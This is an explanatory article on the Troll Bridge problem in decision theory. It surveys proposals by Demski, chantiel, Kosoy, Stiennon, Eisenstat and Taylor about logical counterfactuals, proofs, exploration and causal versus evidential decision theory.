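An agent might follow proofs loosely without being specially designed to. In a 2022 discussion, a reader asked whether the problem would disappear if the agent acted on a proof with only 99.9% probability, since real agents are fallible. The reply was that this can block the proof, but that adjusting the agent's policy for this purpose is ad hoc, as Demski had complained. The reader answered that even an agent built to follow proofs exactly would not believe that it always will, because something random could go wrong.

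Slips like this break the argument at stage 4. If the agent crosses even though PA has proved E, it may have slipped. The original troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent, so the bridge would hold and E would be false.

The agent may still refuse to cross when the proof is blocked. Suppose the agent that uses probabilities thinks there is a 1% chance that PA is inconsistent, and that it would cross if so. If PA is consistent, it expects to choose the stream but to slip onto the bridge once in a thousand rounds. Crossing is then about ten times as likely to come from an inconsistency as from a slip, so the expected payoff conditional on crossing is about −8.2, and the agent stays off. If it instead expects to choose the bridge when PA is consistent, that payoff is about 9.8, and it crosses. In both cases the agent does what it expected to do. The refusal now depends on the agent's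 initial beliefs, which Demski considers a milder problem than a refusal that no initial belief can prevent.

The troll can also count a slip as a dumb reason for crossing. Slips then have the same effect as random exploration, and the proof for exploring agents applies again.

### Deciding when to stop thinking

People might get across the bridge by not thinking about it too hard. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, chantiel said they would reason that the troll punishes only bad reasons for crossing and that, being generally reasonable, they would probably be fine. They would stop there, knowing that some agents who think for longer end up refusing to cross.

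To turn this into a design, chantiel gave an EDT agent an extra action, "stop thinking about this". The agent regularly considers this action and evaluates it like any other. If a line of thought looks dangerous, the agent can drop it before reaching the proof. The agent might also choose a method of reasoning that gives a warning before reaching a harmful conclusion.

This would block stage 2, since PA could prove E without the agent ever finding the proof. It might also undermine stage 4, because an agent that crosses although PA proves E may have deliberately avoided the reasoning that leads to E. The agent would consider that sensible, so chantiel did not think the troll should count it as dumb. chantiel acknowledged that there might be another harmful proof about an agent that steers its own thinking, but expected it to be more complicated and harder to find.

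Demski's first question was how the agent decides to stop reasoning. If it stops because of the proof about the bridge, it has already found the proof. Otherwise, it needs a general way to tell when more thinking will hurt, even though more thinking usually helps. Demski calls this the problem of logical updatelessness and regards it as another hard problem that the proposal assumes is already solved. Until it is solved, he considers the design only "evidential reasoning within conveniently placed limits" and not a complete decision theory.

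An ordinary EDT agent can't stop reasoning early, because it has to finish calculating its expectations before it can compare actions. The proposal therefore requires an agent whose beliefs improve as it thinks, such as one based on a logical inductor. Such an agent's early beliefs are unreliable. If it wrongly concludes that a line of thought is dangerous, it stops pursuing it and has no way to discover the mistake.

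Demski's main objection combines this with the fact that the proof is short. The agent must stop early to avoid finding it, but useful beliefs take a long time to form. Suppose the proof takes a thousand steps to find and sensible beliefs about the bridge take a million. An agent that stops after 500 steps has little basis for deciding anything, including whether to stop, and an agent that waits for sensible beliefs will already have found the proof. Checking a few proofs before deciding whether to look at more does not help either, because the harmful one may be among the first few.

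chantiel had a further argument for the approach. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can out-compute the predictor, the agent also does worse by thinking too much. Any good decision theory must handle that problem, and chantiel thought the most obvious way was to control what the agent thinks about. The same control would then solve Troll Bridge for free. Policy selection shows that this does not follow automatically, since it handles that version of Newcomb's problem but, according to Demski's sketch, still fails at the bridge.

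### Returning to an earlier state of belief

In chantiel's second proposal, an agent that finds the proof before it can stop might still recover by restoring its earlier beliefs, marking that line of reasoning as forbidden, and thinking about something else. Stage 2 then fails because the agent finds the proof but does not keep believing its conclusion.

It is hard to choose when the agent should roll back. An agent that rolled back after every piece of bad news would ignore all evidence against its plans. chantiel suggested letting the agent choose its own rule by its usual decision procedure. The agent would see that "undo any thought that lowers my expected payoff" leads to self-deception and poor results, and might choose a narrower rule, such as "undo any proof of the Troll Bridge kind". It would need to choose the rule before doing much other thinking, or it might find a harmful proof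 before it had a suitable rule.

Demski replied that several people had argued for rollback over the years and that it had never appealed to him. If the agent restores its earlier state exactly, it will reason in the same way and find the proof again. So it has to change something, for example by adding the mark that forbids a line of reasoning. The result only resembles the earlier state, and the agent may be able to work out what it forgot from the different path its reasoning now takes.

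Letting the agent use only information it had before the dangerous thought could avoid leaving such clues. But then the agent has to recognize the danger in advance, so this is again a proposal about when to stop reasoning.

Even perfect forgetting can fail. Demski imagines a powerful predictor, Omega, that has chosen a target action. Omega rewards the agent for taking this action and punishes it for taking any other, but only if the agent at some point realizes that Omega is doing this. The possible outcomes are:

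| What the agent learns | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It never realizes what Omega is doing | Acts as usual | Omega leaves it alone |
| It realizes and remembers | Takes the target action | Reward |
| It realizes and then rolls back | Acts as usual, unaware of the target | Probably punishment |

Rolling back puts the agent in the worst position, because Omega responds to what the agent once knew, but the agent no longer knows how to respond. Demski calls this "phony updatelessness". The agent pretends never to have learned something. This may fool a naive predictor, but not one that examines how the agent reached its present state.

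Demski nonetheless agrees with chantiel that a solution must separate what the agent expects from what it can prove. An agent whose expectations follow every proved implication will refuse to cross. They disagree about whether the proof is genuine evidence about crossing. Stopping and rolling back assume that it is, and that the agent must ignore it. Demski denies that it is evidence about what crossing would cause, so he thinks an agent could learn of it and still cross.

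### Learners that do not reason by proof

Stage 2 does not arise for an agent that never changes its beliefs because of a proof. Typical reinforcement learners are agents of this kind, as are *infra-Bayesian* agents, which represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and choose the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff over that set. Using sets lets an agent work with hypotheses that describe only part of its environment.

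In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski wrote that an agent must respect logic to solve Troll Bridge in a meaningful way, that infra-Bayesian agents do not, and that it was unclear how to make them do so. Kosoy, who works on the infra-Bayesian approach, asked for a simple scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it does not respect logic.

Demski did not have one and said he was claiming only that nobody knows how to pose an interesting Troll Bridge problem for an agent that doesn't respect logic. The obvious candidate, a troll that punishes exploration, fails his first test for a real Troll Bridge. On this view, nobody has shown that infra-Bayesian agents fail, but their design also doesn't show how an agent that follows proofs should reason its way across.

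Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the logic of □, but did not know what this would show. Kosoy also pointed to a design called Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent is uncertain about both the world and the results of computations. The agent can learn from those results, so thinking can change its beliefs about the world.

An agent that learns from computations could also learn about proofs. One commenter worried more generally that a system that does not run on proofs might still come to implement something much like logic, with something much like inconsistency, and that a troll could make the explosion depend on that inconsistency. Demski agreed that this was a serious concern. He said that a logical inductor with no logic built in does not seem to have a Troll Bridge problem at first, but would become vulnerable if it came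 to believe strongly in a system like PA.

Demski considers a deeper explanation important for understanding counterfactuals, but he does not claim that anyone is likely to need one to align AI systems with human goals if training does solve the problem in practice.

### Exploring at every stage

Nisan Stiennon's suggestion keeps both logic and exploration, but spreads the exploration throughout the agent's thinking. It grew out of work on problems where the agents that succeed are those with good counterfactuals. As Stiennon explains in *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a logical inductor already assigns probabilities to combinations of statements. The remaining problem is how an agent should condition on an action with negligible probability.

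Exploration keeps the probability from becoming negligible, but it fails when a predictor cannot tell whether the agent is exploring. Stiennon improved on this with early exploration, in which an early stage of the inductor explores.

In a follow-up, Stiennon defined an agent that estimates the payoff of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, unless exploration overrides the choice. The agent's observation contains coded information about a hidden state of the world and about whether it is exploring. To evaluate an action, the agent does the following:

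1. It uses the observation to infer the hidden state.
2. It sets the observation aside but keeps what it inferred about the state.
3. It then conditions on the action.

The third step works because exploration is independent of the hidden state, so every action has some chance of occurring in every state. Stiennon proved that this agent gets the highest payoff possible in the framework. Its estimate for the action it takes is also usually accurate. If it explores with probability ε and is not exploring now, the error is less than 4√ε times the maximum payoff with probability at least 1 − √ε. For ε = 0.0001, the error is below 4% of the maximum at least 99% of the time.

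These results do not cover Troll Bridge. In Stiennon's framework, the payoff depends only on the action and the hidden state, but the troll also responds to whether the agent chose the action or took it by exploring. Stiennon expected that the agent would be afraid to cross if the framework were extended to include the troll.

Stiennon suspected that the solution was to explore at every time step of a logical inductor. If the troll punishes exploration at step n, exploration at step n − 1 still succeeds. This would block stage 4, because a crossing that did not come from a high expectation could have come from exploration that the troll ignores, in which case the bridge would hold. The agent would also see some exploratory crossings succeed, which the exploring agents that refuse never see.

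Stiennon had not worked out the idea. It depends on a troll that punishes exploration at only some steps, whereas Demski's troll punishes any crossing not made because crossing is a good idea. A troll that followed this rule would presumably also punish exploration at step n − 1 and every earlier step.

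## Proposals that separate counterfactuals from proofs

An agent could accept a proof that crossing yields −10 and still cross. Let E again be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". If PA proved E, an agent that respects logic would have to believe it, and its conditional expectation for crossing would be −10. But the agent could base its choice on a separate estimate of what crossing would cause, and believing E need not lower that estimate.

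For the agent with probabilities, this blocks the step in the proof that concludes that the agent cannot have crossed because of a good expectation. That step assumes the agent compares conditional expectations. If it compares counterfactual expectations, it may have crossed because crossing looked best, and then the bridge holds. So PA cannot prove that a proof of E would make E true, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

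Demski uses the term "causal decision theory" (CDT) broadly enough to cover any agent of this kind. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he explains that he became less doubtful about this approach when he realized that Eisenstat had never thought it required a theory of what causes what in logic.

### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

Eisenstat treated counterfactuals much as many people treat probabilities. The laws of probability only exclude incoherent beliefs, such as a 70% chance of rain together with a 70% chance of no rain. They do not determine how likely rain is. Demski thinks that anyone trying to invent these laws would have made a mistake by first looking for the objectively correct belief in every situation. On the subjective theory, people who look for the correct logical counterfactuals make the same mistake, because many different counterfactual beliefs can be rational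 and a theory should only state the few constraints they must meet.

Demski calls the most minimal version *permissive CDT*. Let C(A|B) mean "if B were the case, A would be the case". The theory has one basic axiom:

C(A|B) ∧ B → A

In words, if B is true, then whatever would happen if B were true does happen. An agent that believes crossing would yield 10 can therefore test this belief by crossing. The axiom doesn't constrain beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take. Demski allows further axioms only if they are weak enough that an agent may still rationally take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

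At the bridge, E and the axiom together imply that if crossing would yield 10, the agent does not cross. This is a prediction about the agent's action and does not lower the value of crossing. Demski left open which further axioms would make the agent refuse again.

Permissive CDT does without a chicken rule or forced exploration, because an agent can have a counterfactual belief about an action to which it gives probability zero. The agent experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. Like Appel, Demski prefers this to forced exploration, which would eventually lead to a disaster. However, the agent may never try a harmless action that it wrongly considers too risky.

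### The Dutch book argument

Demski nevertheless rejects permissive CDT because of a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss (*Dutch Book Arguments*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If an agent gives an action some probability, a bookmaker can profit from any gap between the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for that action. Demski first made the argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and published a more rigorous version in 2020.

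A small version of Newcomb's problem shows how the bets work. One box contains $1. A bigger box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Suppose the agent gives itself a 50% chance of taking only the big box. Its conditional expectations are $10 for taking the big box alone and $1 for taking both. If its counterfactuals follow physical causes, its choice cannot change what is in the big box. It then gives that box a 50% chance of being full whatever it does, so its counterfactual expectations are $5 for taking the big box alone and $6 for taking both.

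The bookmaker proceeds as follows:

1. Before the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers it a contract for $2. If the agent takes only the big box, the contract pays the agent's winnings minus $5. If the agent takes both boxes, the contract pays nothing.
2. The agent expects to win $10 if it takes only the big box, so the contract would then pay $5. The chance of this is one half, so the contract is worth $2.50, and the agent buys it.
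3. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $1.
4. The agent now evaluates its options by their counterfactual expectations. If it took only the big box, it would expect to win $5, so the contract would be worth nothing. If it took both boxes, the contract would pay nothing. Selling is better in either case.
5. The agent has paid $2 and received $1, so it loses $1 on the bets whichever boxes it takes.

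If the counterfactual expectation is higher than the conditional one, the bookmaker reverses the contract. In general, if the agent assigns probability p to an action and its two expectations differ by g, it values the contract at p × g. This limits how much the bookmaker can gain.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), a related philosophy paper, describes two scenarios in which an agent that follows causal decision theory voluntarily loses money. In the first, the agent makes a single choice and loses money on average. The second extends this to a Dutch book with choices at different times.

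### Objections to the bets

The bookmaker only needs to know the two expectations and the probability of the action. The agent knows all of these too, so the bookmaker needs no inside information.

Another objection is that the agent has good reason to change its mind, because it knows more when it chooses than when it bought the contract. Demski replies that it observes nothing new in between. Even if it did learn something, it should not buy a contract that it will sell at a loss whatever it learns.

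A defender of CDT can also argue that the agent is certain what it will do. An agent with these counterfactuals prefers $6 to $5, so it may be sure that it will take both boxes. The contract is then worth nothing to the agent, so the bookmaker cannot sell it. Demski concedes that in this case the two expectations only have to agree about the action the agent actually takes. He thinks realistic agents are rarely that sure, although the possible loss shrinks with the uncertainty. If the agent gives itself a 1% chance of taking only the big box, the contract is worth about 10 cents.

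A commenter argued that the Dutch book fails if the agent is uncertain only because it sometimes explores at random. The agent sells the contract back when it makes its preferred choice, but the contract is worthless in that case. The contract has value only when the agent chooses at random, and then the agent might still hold it. Demski replied that CDT is meant to give good advice to every agent, including one that explores, and that it still recommends the losing trades even if random moves sometimes prevent the agent from carrying them out.

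The argument also assumes that buying the contract does not influence the agent's later choice. Demski would make the bets so small that they could affect that choice only if two options were almost exactly tied. Traditional Dutch book arguments similarly assume that bets do not affect the events they concern.

Eisenstat came to accept the argument. Demski concludes from it only that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree. The argument does not show that agents should use EDT, which still fails at the bridge.

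### An agent that may never learn to take one box

Permissive CDT may also prevent an agent from learning from experience. Suppose the agent faces the same Newcomb problem repeatedly, and its beliefs are the prices in a betting market, as in a logical inductor. "Physical" traders believe that the choice cannot affect the contents of the box. "Logical" traders believe that taking only the big box yields $10 and taking both yields $1. The logical traders always predict the actual payoff correctly, so one would expect them to grow rich and take over the market.

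When the agent is almost certain to take both boxes, there is nothing to learn, because both groups expect that to yield $1. The informative case is the one in which the agent is undecided. Suppose the physical traders have most of the money and therefore set the prices:

| What the market is pricing | Price before the choice | Price after taking only the big box | Price after taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
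| Payoff if the agent takes only the big box | $5 | $10 | $0 |
| Payoff if the agent takes both boxes | $6 | $11 | $1 |

The price for the chosen action moves to the actual payoff, as the axiom requires. The price for the other action moves to what the physical traders now believe it would have yielded. If the agent takes only the big box and finds $10, the traders conclude that taking both would have yielded $11.

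A logical trader bets that the first price is too low and the second too high. Whichever action the agent takes, the trader gains $5 on the bet about that action and loses $5 on the other bet. The trader breaks even although its prediction for the chosen action was right, because no one ever observes the payoff of the other action. The physical traders can therefore stay in control, and the agent may keep taking both boxes for $1 indefinitely.

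Demski did not prove that this must happen, but he had tried and failed to show that the logical traders would win. A commenter suggested that the price for the untaken action might stay the same, which would let the logical traders profit from their correct predictions. Demski said this would be great, but he expected the price to change, since the physical traders learn from the payoff what was in the box.

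Eisenstat once argued that an agent could reasonably hold on to the physical view. The agent might suspect that the predictor fills the big box only when the agent takes it as an experiment. Taking the box for any other reason would then yield nothing, and no experiment could disprove the suspicion. Demski agrees that learning is impossible in such a case. But he doubts that this justifies a way of learning that can favor the physical view forever, since agents should be able to solve problems such as 5-and-10 simply by experimenting.

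### Restrictive CDT

By 2021 Demski had rejected permissive CDT because of the Dutch book. He had also rejected the reasoning behind EDT, which he calls the *inferential theory* of counterfactuals, because of the Troll Bridge problem.

Under Demski's compromise, *restrictive CDT*, counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in situations that actually arise but may differ in hypothetical ones. Extra constraints should make the two expectations converge as the agent gains experience, but must not make them equal by definition, because a proof of E would then lower both and the agent would again refuse to cross.

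Demski illustrates this with an agent whose counterfactual expectations happen to be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying off. If these values are part of its code, and the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, one can check the result exactly:

1. The agent compares 10 with 0 and crosses. PA can verify this, so it proves that the agent crosses.
2. Given that the agent crosses, E is true exactly when the bridge explodes. So PA proves that E is equivalent to □⊥.
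3. To apply Löb's theorem to E, PA would have to prove □E → E, which is now equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥.
4. If PA proved this, Löb's theorem would imply that PA proves □⊥. But □⊥ is false, and PA proves only truths.
5. PA therefore does not prove E. The agent crosses, and the bridge holds.

If PA proved E, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would be −10 while its counterfactual expectation stayed at 10. PA does not prove E, so this disagreement never arises.

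The agent's conditional expectation for crossing depends on how far it trusts PA. Suppose it gives PA a 1% chance of being inconsistent. It would cross whether or not PA is consistent, so crossing is not evidence of an inconsistency, and the obvious risk calculation now gives the right answer, 9.8. A counterfactual expectation of 9.8 would match this, and Demski's example simplifies both to 10.

The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who decides differently from EDT. Since EDT agents do not cross, no one could cross safely, and staying off the bridge would not be foolish.

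An agent also needs a way to make the two expectations agree, and Demski expects experiments to provide it. If the expectations keep disagreeing about crossing, a sufficiently patient agent that does not fear a trap has a reason to cross occasionally to find out which is right. After many safe crossings, both expectations should reflect that record. The agent in the usual Troll Bridge problem never builds this record because it refuses to cross.

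In 2021, Demski described what restrictive CDT should achieve and listed the open mathematical questions, but he did not construct the theory. His post calls the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled" if the mathematics works out, though he said in the comments that he wished he had put this more modestly.

### Contracts with a refund

One way to build such a theory might be to change how the market settles bets on actions. In the Newcomb example, the logical traders lose their bets on the action the agent doesn't take. If the market refunded those bets, each trader would gain $5 on the chosen action and get back the money staked on the other. The logical traders would grow richer, and the agent would learn to take only the big box.

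Logical inductors allow a form of conditional bet, but it does not solve Troll Bridge. To bet that the bridge is safe if the agent crosses, a trader buys shares in "the agent crosses and the payoff is 10" and covers the possible loss with shares in "the agent does not cross". But a proof of E makes the first kind of share worthless at once. The conditional probability of a safe crossing falls to zero, and the agent refuses to cross.

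Demski's *conditional contract* joins the two parts so that no one can trade them separately. Suppose a contract costs 90 cents, pays $1 if the agent crosses safely, pays nothing if the bridge explodes, and refunds the 90 cents if the agent stays off. A trader who sees a proof of E might sell the contract, but would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded. A proof alone therefore gives traders no sure profit, so the price can stay high.

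The agent would probably still need a chicken rule, because a contract on an action it never takes is always refunded. Even with this rule, the argument for the explosion fails. A proof of E does not rule out that the agent crossed because the contract prices made crossing look better, which is a good reason.

This approach requires a new account of conditional probability. The usual definition of the probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B. Some philosophers, including Alan Hájek, treat conditional probability as basic, partly because the usual definition fails when B has probability zero. As far as Demski knows, philosophers still accept the formula when B has a nonzero probability. He would reject it even then, which he suspects is more radical.

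Demski admitted that the contract "sounds like a huge hack". He, Eisenstat and Garrabrant thought someone had already worked out something similar for logical induction, but they could not quickly reconstruct it. Demski thought that version probably still let proofs determine the prices.

### Disbelieving a proof, and choosing where to start

chantiel objected that such an agent would have to ignore conclusive evidence. In the hypothetical case, it would have proved that crossing yields −10 and decided to cross, while still expecting crossing to go well. chantiel doubted that an agent able to do this could be trusted to use counterfactuals sensibly elsewhere.

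Demski replied that this was exactly the sacrifice he was making. He would call the agent's estimate wrong in logic rather than wrong in reality. He cares that the agent gets the payoff it predicted for the action it takes. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges has good evidence for its estimate. If the agent works as he intends, it will never find the proof it would have to ignore.

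Another commenter asked how the agent is supposed to arrive at its counterfactuals. Giving it the belief that crossing yields 10 assumes the answer. One could just as well give it the belief that crossing yields −10, and it would then stay off the bridge and never discover a mistake. The commenter argued that this belief would even be correct, since the bridge would explode if such an agent crossed. They wanted a method that made crossing depend only on how likely the agent thinks PA is to be consistent.

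The commenter also suspected that a real method for deriving counterfactuals would be vulnerable to a modified troll. Suppose the agent derives its counterfactuals in a system X, which follows much the same rules as PA. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and X is inconsistent. The original proof then works with "X proves" in place of "PA proves". Keeping X separate from PA doesn't help, because the agent still acts on what X proves.

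Demski answered that he wanted the rules for counterfactuals to be too weak to support this argument. He would drop the step from "A and B are not both true" to "if B were true, A would have no chance of being true". The commenter thought that if removing some rule solved the problem, one could remove it from the agent's ordinary logic and do without a second system.

Demski conceded that a bad starting point could still lead the agent to refuse, for example if the wrong traders began with most of the money. Under his theory, crossing and refusing can both be rational, and he said he had no proposal for ruling out the refusal.

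It is not even settled what kind of thing a counterfactual is. C(A|B) is a statement, which can be part of longer statements. A reader suggested using a number instead, for how strongly one would expect A if B were true. Demski had hoped that the probability of the statement would equal this number. The corresponding claim for ordinary conditional probability is known as Stalnaker's thesis. It treats P(B|A) as the probability of a special statement A ⇒ B, and it leads to an absurd result:

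1. P(A ⇒ B) is the average of its values when B is true and when B is false, weighted by P(B) and P(¬B).
2. By the thesis, the first value is P(B|A ∧ B), which is 1, and the second is P(B|A ∧ ¬B), which is 0.
3. So P(A ⇒ B) = P(B), and by the thesis P(B|A) = P(B).

This would mean that no statement is ever evidence for or against another. Demski acknowledged that his own hope might fail for similar reasons.

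### Taylor's alternatives

Jessica Taylor, another decision theory researcher, rejects logical counterfactuals altogether. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a robot that learns its own source code, A, and takes action X. Taylor doubts that anyone can give a satisfactory account of the contradictory world in which A returns Y instead.

Taylor's first alternative is *counterfactual nonrealism*, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Before it acts, the robot does not know what it will do, so it can usefully consider ordinary statements like "if I do Y, this follows". Once it knows that it did X, every statement beginning "if I did Y" is trivially true. Proof-based agents already reason this way. One drawback is that an observer who knows more than the robot will reach different conclusions about its options,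 which makes it hard to judge another agent's choice.

Demski objected in the comments that Troll Bridge counts against nonrealism. Taylor agreed that Troll Bridge is a problem for agents with a chicken rule, and that nonrealism probably requires one. Demski thought that a nonrealist could avoid the problem by treating conditional probability as basic, which is the idea behind his later contracts. An agent could also avoid it by believing in basic counterfactual facts, but then it would no longer be a nonrealist.

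Taylor's second alternative is *policy-dependent source code*. On this view, if the robot had done Y, its source code would not have been A, because something earlier would have led the programmers to write different code. This counterfactual world contains no contradiction. The approach also avoids spurious proofs, which derive from code A that the robot does X, because a robot considering Y no longer assumes that its code is A. Taylor therefore thinks the chicken rule is unnecessary.

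Whether such an agent crosses the bridge depends on which other program it imagines having. One simple choice is its actual program with an added exception that makes it cross. Taylor noted that many such changes are "stupid" and that a troll could punish them.

Demski worried that imagining a different program could mean imagining a very different world. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path that pays 10 and a right path that pays 5, and has learned to go left. A program that still went right after learning this might be most likely to exist in a world where going right pays 100. The agent would then go right because of a payoff that exists only in the imagined world. Taylor replied that imagining the same program acting differently is even stranger, because a program that always maximizes its payoff would have to choose the lower one. She later wrote that policy-dependent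 source code works less well than she had thought.

### Later work

Readers of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* later asked whether anyone had attempted the mathematics, but got no answer in the thread. One commenter had a theory that seemed to fit Demski's description. The commenter roughly estimated that an agent using it would cross the bridge, cooperate with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma and avoid the Dutch book, at least if the agent explores and exploring has the same effects as choosing deliberately. The commenter had not fully formalized the theory, and it did not explain how an agent would learn its counterfactuals.

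Demski had also wanted to compare theories by whether their agents *tile*, meaning that they keep their properties over time even if they can rewrite themselves. He expected permissive CDT to do badly, because an agent that might face a Newcomb-like problem would want to replace it with something better. He hoped to show that restrictive CDT did not have this weakness. Eisenstat had a tiling theorem, but it required feedback on what untaken actions would have led to, which an agent on its own never gets. Demski thought that a human overseer could provide some of this feedback by correcting the estimates that looked most wrong.

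*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory. Earlier work on tiling mostly concerned agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but did not show that such agents tile.
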